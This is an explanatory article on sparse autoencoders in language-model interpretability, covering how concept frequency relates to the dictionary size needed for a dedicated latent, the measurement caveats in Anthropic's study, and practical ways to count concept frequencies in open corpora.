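# Concept frequency and the dictionary size needed to capture a concept

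## What sparse autoencoders are and what it means for one to capture a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds that activity by activating a few units from a very large set. The units are called latents, and the whole set is the SAE's dictionary. Many latents respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular bridge, a country or a type of coding error. Researchers use these dictionaries as a rough inventory of what a language model represents.

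A dictionary can lack latents for concepts that the model has clearly learned. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic trained a dictionary of about 34 million latents on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs on request and name tens of streets in many of them, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. A large part of the reason seems to be that some boroughs seldom come up in text. Explaining why frequency matters requires knowing what an SAE computes and what its training favours.

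### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the "residual stream". The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Its value at one token and one depth is an activation vector, or activation for short. Anthropic's dictionaries work on activations from halfway through Sonnet's layers.

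Most SAE research assumes that a model represents each feature, roughly a unit of meaning, as a direction in this space. If a passage involves London strongly and a question weakly, the activation is a large multiple of the London direction plus a small multiple of the question direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) defend this assumption partly with an old result about word vectors, that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". They were less sure what a feature is. Their working definition was a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they conceded that this is slightly circular.

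*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses "feature" for a concept that the model itself operates on and "latent" for a direction that an SAE has learned, which may or may not encode a feature. Anthropic's papers use "feature" for the SAE's units as well, which makes it easy to forget that a model can have a feature that no latent matches.

A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with D. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The drawback is interference, where one active feature makes several others look slightly active too. Interference causes less trouble when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because sparse features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues showed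 this effect by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Superposition makes a model's own coordinates hard to read, since each coordinate takes part in many features. An SAE re-describes the activation in terms of a much larger set of directions, few of which are active at once. Take an activation **x** and a dictionary of F latents. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder first computes how strongly each latent i is active:

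$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights and a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, along with a constant vector **b**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

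$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The squared error rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the penalty rewards one that uses few latents and uses them weakly. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The penalty multiplies each fᵢ by the length of **d**ᵢ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every **d**ᵢ to compensate. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) dropped the penalty and instead kept the k strongest latents on each token, setting the rest to zero.

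Neither term contains any information about concepts. Experiments have found that latents often match something a person can name, but the match can fail badly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data with known true features, and their SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

### A dictionary with three latents

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition with colours. Three features have to fit into two dimensions, so they point to the corners of an equilateral triangle: red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). Suppose an SAE has three latents, one per colour, and each uses its colour's direction for both **w**ᵢ and **d**ᵢ. Let every offset bᵢ be −0.1, **b** be zero and λ be 0.2. The arithmetic is as follows.

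| Input | Activation | Red, green, blue latents | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, with no blue latent in the dictionary | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, none | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For pure red, the products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the offset and the ReLU turn into 0.9, 0 and 0. Giving 0.9 instead of 1 adds 0.01 to the error but takes 0.02 off the penalty, so it lowers the loss. When red and green occur together, the right two latents fire, though too weakly. When all three colours occur together, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as for no colour at all. The loss is then zero even though the colours are lost. Superposition therefore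 depends on features being sparse, so that they rarely occur together.

The last row of the table is relevant to the boroughs. Suppose that the colours never occur together, that in every thousand tokens red occurs 100 times, green 50 times and blue once, and that the dictionary has room for only two latents. Without a blue latent, the loss on each blue token rises from 0.19 to 1, which adds 0.00081 to the average loss per token. Leaving out green instead would add 0.0405, fifty times as much. Blue is no harder to represent than green, but its latent reduces the average loss by less because blue is rarer.

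Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. Their main simplifying assumptions are that feature directions are exactly perpendicular and that each latent stands for one concept. Under their assumptions, each concept the dictionary omits increases the expected reconstruction error by the probability that the concept occurs.

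In real training, however, the assumption of one concept per latent may not hold. In one small experiment, Mencattini and colleagues trained an SAE with three latents on data with four equally frequent concepts. The latents started close to single concepts, but training rotated them into mixtures because this lowered the error. So a concept that doesn't get its own latent may share one with other concepts.

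Sharing a latent adds the least error when the features point in similar directions. Suppose two equally frequent features are 60 degrees apart, the dictionary has one latent for both, and there is no sparsity penalty. If the latent points at one feature, the squared errors on the two are 0 and 0.75. If it points midway between them, the errors are 0.25 and 0.25, a lower total. Two London boroughs could plausibly share a latent in this way because they appear in similar sentences. A narrow dictionary could then reconstruct activations well with one latent for places in London and none for Croydon.

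### Width, dead latents and feature splitting

The width of a dictionary is its total number of latents. Width is a poor guide to how many concepts a dictionary has room for, because some latents stop activating during training and never recover. Anthropic counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over a sample of 10 million tokens, and only about 12 million latents were alive in the 34-million-latent dictionary. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents by changing the initialisation and adding a loss term that made dead latents activate again.

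A dedicated latent is one whose best description names one specific concept. A latent for places in London, for example, would fire on text about Croydon without being dedicated to Croydon.

General latents often split into more specific ones as a dictionary grows. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) called this feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as ordinary characters. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One fired mainly on letters in base64 text, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more. The San Francisco latent in Anthropic's smallest Sonnet dictionary became two in the next size up and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary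 would return some ideal set of features, and that a small one represents the same set more coarsely.

That conjecture looks too simple, because small dictionaries leave information out as well as blurring it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted latents from wide SAEs into narrower ones trained on the same model. Some latents duplicated what the narrow SAE already had and made its reconstructions worse. Others improved its reconstructions, so they must have added information it had been missing.

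Some of the extra latents in a wider dictionary represent combinations of concepts that a smaller one could already express, rather than rarer or finer concepts. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine. Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in real SAEs, including an "Einstein" latent that they could break down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

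### Three meanings of "captured"

Anthropic's dictionary failed to capture about 40% of the London boroughs in only one sense of the word "capture".

In the strictest sense, a sparse autoencoder captures a concept when it has a latent dedicated to that concept. This is the most convenient case for researchers, who can monitor that one latent's activation to see when the concept is active, or raise and lower it to see how the model's behaviour changes.

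A dictionary can also identify a concept through several latents together. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A search for one latent per concept would miss such combinations, but some tests allow for them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes matching an attribute such as "yellow head" to a set of latents, one of which may stand for yellow in general. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trains classifiers on small groups of latents for a similar reason.

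In the weakest sense, a sparse autoencoder captures a concept if a classifier could learn from labelled examples to tell from the reconstruction x̂ whether the text involves the concept. Since x̂ is a weighted sum of latent directions plus a constant, the latents must also contain this information, but it may be spread thinly over many of them in a pattern with no human-readable description.

Running the classifier on the original activation **x** instead tests whether the model has the information at all. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a classifier reading all 256 dimensions of a physics model's representation predicted one property with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No individual SAE latent passed the validation tests for that property. The model clearly carried the information, but these results do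 not show whether the SAE's reconstruction kept it.

The relation between concept frequency and dictionary size applies only to dedicated latents. A borough with no dedicated latent may still be identifiable from a combination of latents or recoverable from the reconstruction.

Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary is more than 50% likely to have a dedicated latent for a concept once the concept's frequency per token reaches a value slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should therefore need a dictionary with roughly a billion alive latents.

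## How Anthropic related concept frequency to dictionary size

That estimate rests on one short study by Templeton and colleagues, "Feature Completeness". They wanted to know how thoroughly a dictionary covers a subject, for instance whether it has a latent for every major world city. Anthropic published the study on its website in May 2024 and posted it unchanged to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. In their list of key results, Templeton and colleagues state cautiously that there "appears to be a systematic relationship" between concept frequency and dictionary size.

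### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of the fine-tuned Sonnet model that Anthropic was then offering to customers. The training text resembled parts of Sonnet's pretraining data. It contained no images and none of the "Human" and "Assistant" dialogues Anthropic uses for fine-tuning. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

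The widest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but a larger share of them were dead, so the ratio of live latents was much smaller. Templeton and colleagues reported the widths and the rounded shares of dead latents in the table below, and the other columns are calculated from those figures.

| Dictionary | Total latents | Dead latents | Alive latents | One divided by alive latents | The same frequency per billion tokens |
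|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 970 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 370 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 85 |

The largest dictionary therefore had only about eleven times as many alive latents as the smallest.

### The test for a latent

To check whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman". They kept the five latents most active on the last token, by which point the model had processed the whole name.

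Sonnet then described what each of these five latents fires on. A human rater read the descriptions and judged whether any of them specifically named the concept as the most important part of what the latent responds to.

Feynman was also their example of a borderline case. The description "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count, because Feynman is only an example of a wider group. If it said "especially Richard Feynman" instead, it would just barely count. They wrote that most cases were much more clear-cut. The 4M dictionary does have a latent that fires on Feynman's name in discussions of his lectures, interviews and memoirs.

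The rater also accepted a description that named only a subset of the concept. Because of feature splitting, a wide dictionary may have latents for several districts of a city but none for the whole city. Under this rule, it still counts as having a latent for the city.

According to the list of author contributions, one researcher, Hoagy Cunningham, did the whole analysis, including the labelling. Templeton and colleagues do not report a second rater's judgements, so readers cannot tell how often another person would have decided differently.

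### Boroughs and chemical elements

Larger dictionaries covered more concepts. For example, the 4M and 34M dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, while the nearest latents in the 1M dictionary were unrelated to earthquakes. The 34M dictionary captured 60% of London boroughs, or roughly 19 of the 32. Templeton and colleagues took the missing boroughs as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found.

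The 60% figure for boroughs is compatible with the frequency relation but is not evidence for it, because it measures only coverage. Templeton and colleagues did not report how often each borough's name occurs in text, and they did not include boroughs among the categories they used to relate frequency to dictionary size. Many boroughs would have been unsuitable anyway, because that analysis used single words with one main meaning. "Tower Hamlets" is two words, and "Barking" usually refers to the sound dogs make.

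The first direct evidence came from chemical elements. Templeton and colleagues counted how often each element's name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, while elements that rarely or never appeared did not. They searched for each name with a space on either side, so the count for "lead" included the verb.

### The frequency curve

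Templeton and colleagues then extended the analysis to four categories: elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). Each category had 100 to 200 concepts, ranging from common to very rare. The elements category must have included most of the periodic table, since only 118 elements are known.

In all four categories, the larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, the threshold frequency, at which a concept has a 50% chance of having a dedicated latent, was similar across categories and slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. A concept therefore needed a little under 970 occurrences per billion tokens to reach the threshold in the 1M dictionary, and a little under 85 in the 34M dictionary.

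The three dictionaries also appear to follow the same curve. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents, the three separate curves nearly coincided. If p is the concept's frequency per token and N is the number of alive latents, the finding amounts to

$$P(\text{dedicated latent}) \approx g(\log(pN))$$

where g is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that rises from near 0 to near 1 and reaches one half where pN is slightly below 1. The logarithm means that doubling a concept's frequency moves it the same distance along the curve whether the concept was rare or common to begin with.

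A concept that occurs 300 times per billion tokens has a pN of 0.31 in the 1M dictionary, 0.82 in the 4M dictionary and 3.5 in the 34M dictionary. The 1M dictionary probably lacks a latent for it, the 4M dictionary has a roughly even chance of having one, and the 34M dictionary probably has one. A concept that occurs 3,400 times per billion tokens has a pN of 3.5 in the 1M dictionary, so it should be as likely to have a latent there as the rarer concept is in the 34M dictionary.

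If N were the total number of latents instead of the number alive, the 1M and 34M curves would shift apart by a factor of about 2.8, because nearly all latents in the 1M dictionary were alive but only about a third of those in the 34M dictionary were. Anyone applying the relation to another dictionary therefore needs to know how many of its latents are alive, as well as its total size.

### Why the threshold might be one over the number of latents

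A simple theory predicts this kind of relation. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features. Like Mencattini and colleagues, they assume that features are perpendicular and that each latent represents one feature. In their simplest case, where a feature is either present at full strength or absent, giving a latent to a feature of frequency p reduces the average loss by p(1 − λ).

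The best use of N latents is then to give one to each of the N most common features. The threshold for getting a latent is therefore the frequency of the N-th most common feature, which is proportional to 1/N under Zipf's law. Templeton and colleagues also mention Zipf's law, but only as a speculative explanation.

This theory predicts a sharp cut-off, with a latent for every feature above the threshold and none for any feature below it, but the measured curve is gradual. Errors in the counts or ratings would blur the cut-off, and so would real differences between concepts. For example, two equally common concepts may change the model's activations by different amounts, so a latent for one would reduce the loss more than a latent for the other.

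Michaud and colleagues also describe one way the relation could fail. Some features may vary continuously along several dimensions, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering one of these features with more and more latents. When they trained small SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle. They then simulated a case where the most common feature behaved like this and every other feature was simple. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE found only 3 million features.

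If real SAEs behaved this way, many rare concepts could lack a latent even when a large number of latents were alive. Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether real SAEs do this. Some of their other experiments were more reassuring, because extra latents soon stopped helping when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction.

### How precise the measurement is

Templeton and colleagues published the curve as a plot, without an equation, a slope or the exact value of pN at the 50% point. The text also gives no margin of error. A reader can tell that a concept with a pN of 0.3 is less than 50% likely to have a latent, but cannot reliably estimate the probability.

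The number of concepts also limits precision, because only concepts near the threshold help locate it. If 20 concepts in one category had about the same frequency and 10 of them had latents, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from roughly 30% to 70%. Combining the four categories would narrow this range if they share one threshold.

The number of alive latents also varies only elevenfold, which is a narrow range for establishing a scaling relation. If the threshold fell as 1/N^0.9 or 1/N^1.1 instead of 1/N, the curves for the smallest and largest dictionaries would separate by less than 30%. That gap would be hard to see on a logarithmic axis covering a wide range of frequencies. The data therefore support a threshold that falls roughly in inverse proportion to N, but small departures could have gone unnoticed, and their effect would grow over a wider range of N.

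The alive count for the 34M dictionary may be too low, because a sample of 10 million tokens can miss latents that rarely fire. A latent that fires only on a concept occurring 85 times per billion tokens would fire an average of 0.85 times in that sample. If the occurrences were independent, it would have a 43% chance of never firing, in which case Templeton and colleagues would have wrongly counted it as dead. Many latents fire weakly on related text, which makes this mistake less likely. The problem hardly affects the 1M dictionary, where a latent for a concept at the threshold would fire about ten times in the sample.

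It would matter less if the name search missed half of all mentions of every concept. All three curves would shift by the same factor and still coincide, and only the 50% point would be wrong. The finding that the threshold falls as dictionaries grow is therefore more secure than the finding that it lies just below 1/N.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra latents alone. Templeton and colleagues found that the best numbers of latents and training steps both rise with the computing budget, and they used this analysis to choose the length of the 34M run. They trained each SAE on its data only once, so more steps meant more text. If the larger dictionaries were trained on more text, that text also contained more examples of each rare concept, and the study cannot separate the effect of the extra examples from that of the extra latents.

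### Whose training data matters

A concept's frequency could matter for two reasons. If the concept is rare in the SAE's training text, using a latent to represent it does little to reduce the SAE's training loss. If it is rare in the language model's training text, the model may represent it poorly, and any SAE would have less to extract. The two bodies of text were very similar in Anthropic's study, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell the two explanations apart.

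Some evidence suggests that the model's own data matters. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations such as the one between a country and its currency in OLMo, a family of open models. The model's representation of a relation was closer to linear when the paired terms occurred together more often in the pretraining text, with a correlation of 0.82. This matters for SAEs because they are designed to find features that are directions in activation space. However, the experiment did not involve SAEs and concerned relations rather than individual concepts.

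The SAE's data probably matters too. In the discussion under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one researcher reported finding only chess latents in an SAE trained only on chess data. But the language model had also been fine-tuned on chess, so this example does not distinguish between the explanations either. Another participant suggested training SAEs on different mixtures of English and Arabic text until a latent for Arabic appears. This test would be cleaner because the language model would stay fixed, so any change would have to come from the SAE's data.

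If the dictionary size needed to capture a concept depends on how often the concept appears in the SAE's training data, researchers could obtain a latent for a rare concept by adding text about it to that data. The extra text might not help if the concept's frequency in the model's training data matters instead.

### Evidence from other models

No one appears to have published a replication of the frequency curve on an open model, although researchers have released SAEs of several widths for the same open models. A replication would need to test the same list of concepts at each width, count how often the concepts occur in text like the SAEs' training data, and check whether the curves coincide after multiplying frequency by the number of alive latents.

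Some projects with similar aims measured other things. In *Scaling Monosemanticity on a Small LLaMA (and What Broke Along the Way)*, Pesjak tried to reproduce the general shape of Anthropic's results on a small open model by finding meaningful latents and using them to steer it. Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries were generally better at recovering features they expected to exist, but they were not testing how recovery depends on frequency.

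The closest evidence from an open model concerns individual tokens rather than concepts. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) ranked the tokens of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, by frequency and checked which had latents that respond to a single token. At the first layer, 66.5% of these latents matched tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, and 27.8% matched rarer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the rarer group has more than four times as many tokens. A token ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 therefore had, on average, about ten times as many latents as a rarer one.

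The 1,000 most common tokens make up 2% of the vocabulary and matched 5.7% of the single-token latents, so each had nearly as many latents as a token in the middle group. Their small share of the latents is therefore not strong evidence against the idea that frequent items get latents first. The shortage of latents for rare tokens fits Anthropic's result, but it does not show whether the cut-off moves in inverse proportion to the number of alive latents.

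*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which the most common tokens each have their own latent and less common tokens share one with tokens of similar meaning. Rarity also seems to matter for images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* reports that an SAE trained on bird photographs had no dedicated latent for purple underparts, and attributes this to how few of the photographs show them.

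Work on synthetic data supports the general idea but often assumes part of the conclusion. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial test data for SAEs, gives its features Zipf-like frequencies by default and notes that very rare features are hard to learn. *Position* (2025) considers whether separate training runs learn the same latents, and concludes that the link between a feature's frequency and its reproducibility strengthens as dictionaries grow. Neither result shows where the threshold lies in a real language model.

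Later papers sometimes treat the relation as better established than it is. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) cites Templeton and colleagues for the finding that reliably capturing rare concepts takes dictionaries with billions of features. Templeton and colleagues projected that figure from their largest dictionary, which had about 12 million alive latents. They measured the relation in one layer of one model, using concepts that a single concrete noun can name.

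## Counting how often a concept occurs

To apply the relation to a new concept, a researcher must first estimate how often the concept occurs per token. Any error in this estimate changes the result by the same factor, so doubling the true frequency halves the number of alive latents the concept appears to need. Templeton and colleagues searched for each name with a space on either side. Anyone who counts a different concept has to decide which text to search, what to search for and what counts as one occurrence.

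### The SAE's text or the model's text

Sonnet and its SAEs were trained on very similar text, so Anthropic needed only one count but could not tell whether the frequency that matters is the one in the model's text or the one in the SAEs' text. In other projects the two texts can differ. If a language model was trained on a lot of code but its SAE was trained only on encyclopaedia articles, buffer overflows will be much rarer in the SAE's text than in the model's. When the texts differ, it is safest to count in both and report both results.

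*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* gives some idea of how often a model must see a relation before representing it linearly. For each of 25 factual relations, the researchers used eight examples to fit a linear formula. It converts the model's activation for a subject (such as a country), **s**, into its later activation for the matching object (such as the capital), **o**:

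$$\mathbf{o} \approx W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here W is a matrix and **b** is a constant vector. If the formula is accurate, a researcher can use it to edit the subject's activation and change the model's answer. For example, the right edit to the activation for Miles Davis makes the model predict that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that work, and the researchers treated relations scoring above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

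They also counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, at eight points in OLMo's training between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, relations scored above 0.9 on average once their pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times, whether this happened early or late in training. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, an open model of similar size, and about 4,000 for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model.

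These thresholds are counts of occurrences, whereas Anthropic's threshold is a rate. Over 2 trillion tokens, 1,000 occurrences is a rate of 0.5 per billion tokens, while the threshold for Anthropic's largest dictionary is about 85 per billion. If single concepts behave like these relations, any concept near the dictionary's threshold appears in that much training text far more often than the model needs to learn it. The missing latents would then be a failure of the SAE, and the model's exposure to concepts would become the limit only for dictionaries with about two billion alive latents.

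That comparison is rough because it rests on three models and on pairs of terms. A model can also know rare facts without representing them linearly. Given a few examples, the larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The causality score for this relation was 44%. A wider SAE might not help with such knowledge.

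Outsiders cannot count how often a concept occurs in a closed model's training text. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* tests a way to estimate how often a model has seen a term from how linear its representations are. A predictor fitted on OLMo came within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of the objects tested on GPT-J, compared with 31% for always guessing the average frequency. Some errors were enormous. For the constellation Boötes, the predictor estimated 974,550 occurrences when the true count was 2,817. Counting in a similar open corpus is probably more reliable.

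### Searching an open corpus

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that can count how often a phrase occurs in 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 20 milliseconds on average. The engine stores a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, so all the occurrences of a phrase are next to one another. It finds the first and last occurrences and calculates the count from their positions in the list.

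Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists corpora including the Pile (383 billion tokens of web pages, books, papers and code) and RedPajama (1.39 trillion tokens). The Pile is a reasonable place to start for studying Sonnet, because Templeton and colleagues took their published examples of what each latent fires on from the Pile and from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Researchers who have trained their own SAE can do better by using the software to index and search their own training text.

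### What a search for a name gets wrong

The word "lead" appears four times in "Lead is toxic. Old pipes contain lead, and lead paint can lead to poisoning." It refers to the metal three times and is a verb once. The table shows what three searches would find.

| Search | Matches | Matches that mean the metal | Mentions of the metal missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lead" with a space on either side | 2 | 1 | 2 |
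| "lead" with anything around it | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| "lead" with anything around it, ignoring capitals | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The second search gets the right total only because it counts the verb and misses the capitalised "Lead". In a larger text it would also match "leader", "misleading" and "pleaded".

Templeton and colleagues mention the false matches for "lead", but their method must also have missed plurals and names followed by a comma or full stop. Missing plurals probably matters more for animals and vegetables than for elements, because people write "carrots" more often than "leads". The thresholds were still similar across the four categories, which suggests that these errors did not differ drastically from one category to another.

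Searching for a concept's English name also misses mentions in other languages, although a single latent may respond to all of them. Templeton and colleagues tested their Golden Gate Bridge latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. In every language, it was the most active latent on average.

Multi-word names are easy to search for, but a search can miscount them. A search for "Tower Hamlets" works well enough, though it misses cases where a line break separates the words. Richmond upon Thames is harder to count because Londoners usually call it Richmond, which is also the name of Virginia's capital.

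Ambiguity mostly affects common words. According to University of Toronto lecture slides, 79% of English words have only one sense in WordNet, a dictionary database. Yet 84% of the words in running text, as sampled in the British National Corpus, have more than one. Counting a rare concept by its name is therefore fairly safe when the name is also rare, as with the element ytterbium. But if a rare concept shares its name with a common word, the count will make the concept look common.

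Anthropic's threshold applies to frequencies from Anthropic's own search, so using a more complete search can cause errors. If the original search missed many mentions, a researcher who caught them all would expect latents for concepts that are too rare to have them. It is better to copy the original search, including its spaces, when using the published threshold. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* allows this because it matches exact characters, including capitalization. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Infini-gram mini* that they indexed 46 terabytes of text this way, including the Pile and three Common Crawl releases from 2025. A more complete count makes sense for researchers who plan to measure a new threshold with it.

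### A worked example

The phrase "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, according to infini-gram. The corpus has 1,386 billion tokens, so the phrase occurs about 1,700 times per billion tokens. By Anthropic's relation, a dictionary would need roughly 590,000 alive latents to have an even chance of containing one for the university.

To check what the phrase refers to, a researcher can read a sample of the matching passages. The sample should be random because the index sorts matches by the words that follow the phrase, so the first hundred might all continue the same way or even be copies of one page.

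Suppose 90 of 100 random passages are about the university and the other 10 only mention its publishing house. The corrected frequency is 90% of the original, or about 1,530 per billion, and the number of alive latents needed rises to about 650,000. The correction makes little difference here because the name is nearly unambiguous.

The correction would matter a great deal for "lead". If only 5 of 100 passages were about the metal, the raw count would be about 20 times too high. The correction would also be imprecise, because the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 2% to 11%. Checking several hundred passages would narrow that interval.

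Requiring a related word nearby is a quicker way to remove false matches. Infini-gram can count places where "lead" occurs within 100 tokens of "pipe", "paint" or "poisoning". When a word has more than 50,000 matches, however, the engine estimates the count from a random subset of documents. According to its documentation, this estimate can be zero even for ordinary combinations such as "birds" and "oil". The method also misses passages about the metal that contain none of the chosen words.

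Reading the matches cannot reveal mentions that the search missed, such as "UW" for the university. To find those, the researcher needs to sample passages in some other way and can then calculate what share of them contain the full name.

### Mentions, documents and tokens

Anthropic's relation uses mentions per token, but some tools count documents, and the difference can decide whether a concept falls above or below a threshold. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* counts 27,094 occurrences of "Princess Diana" in the Pile, or about 71 per billion tokens. This is slightly below the threshold of 85 per billion for Anthropic's largest dictionary. However, the count comes from a tool that searches whole documents. If the tool counted each document once, and documents that mention her do so twice on average, her true frequency is about 141 per billion,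 well above the threshold.

Counting by document can also be inaccurate when a concept is defined by two words that occur together. Training usually splits long documents into sequences of fixed length, so the two words may occur in the same document but never in the same sequence. For the relations in OLMo's data, counts within sequences were only about 6% lower than counts within documents.

The number of tokens depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. One sample of OLMo's training data contains 9.2 billion tokens with Llama 2's tokeniser and 8.0 billion with OLMo's own, a difference of 14%. On the Pile's validation set, a small part held back for testing, the tokenisers of Llama 2 and GPT-2 differ by only 3%. Infini-gram mini measures its corpora in bytes, and one Llama 2 token corresponds to about 3.4 bytes in that validation set.

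A latent's firing rate is also distinct from how often its concept is named. A latent for the University of Washington could fire on more than one of the three tokens in "University of Washington", or on later words about its campus. Templeton and colleagues counted each occurrence of a name once, regardless of how many tokens the latent fired on.

### Concepts without a name to count

Many concepts can occur in a text without being named. A story about a man who hides his debts from his wife involves deception but may never use the word. Templeton and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing concrete nouns, so anyone who applies their relation between frequency and dictionary size to deception needs another way to count how often it occurs.

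One option is to have a language model judge passages by their meaning. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024) describes a trial of this. The researchers gave Claude a short passage and a description of a concept. They asked it to reason about how often the passage mentioned or alluded to the concept and how central the concept was, then score the passage's relevance from 0 to 10. Claude gave a 10 for neuroscience to a passage about nerve fibres failing to grow through scar tissue, though the passage contained neither "brain" nor "neuroscience". Different versions of Claude mostly agreed with one another, and the researchers found their spot checks reassuring.

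Claude's scores were meant to test how reliably latents fire when a concept is present, but they could also give the concept's frequency. Claude rated 160,000 passages of 128 tokens for each of four concepts, or about 20 million tokens per concept. The sample contained too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to analyse. A concept at the frequency threshold for Anthropic's largest dictionary would occur fewer than twice in 20 million tokens.

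Rating more passages costs more and makes false positives a serious problem. At 85 occurrences per billion tokens, about one passage in 92,000 contains the concept, assuming one occurrence per passage. If the model wrongly gave a high score to one passage in 1,000, there would be about 92 false positives for every true one. People would have to check the high-scoring passages before trusting the count. Filtering passages by keyword first could cut the cost, but the count would again miss passages that lack the expected words.

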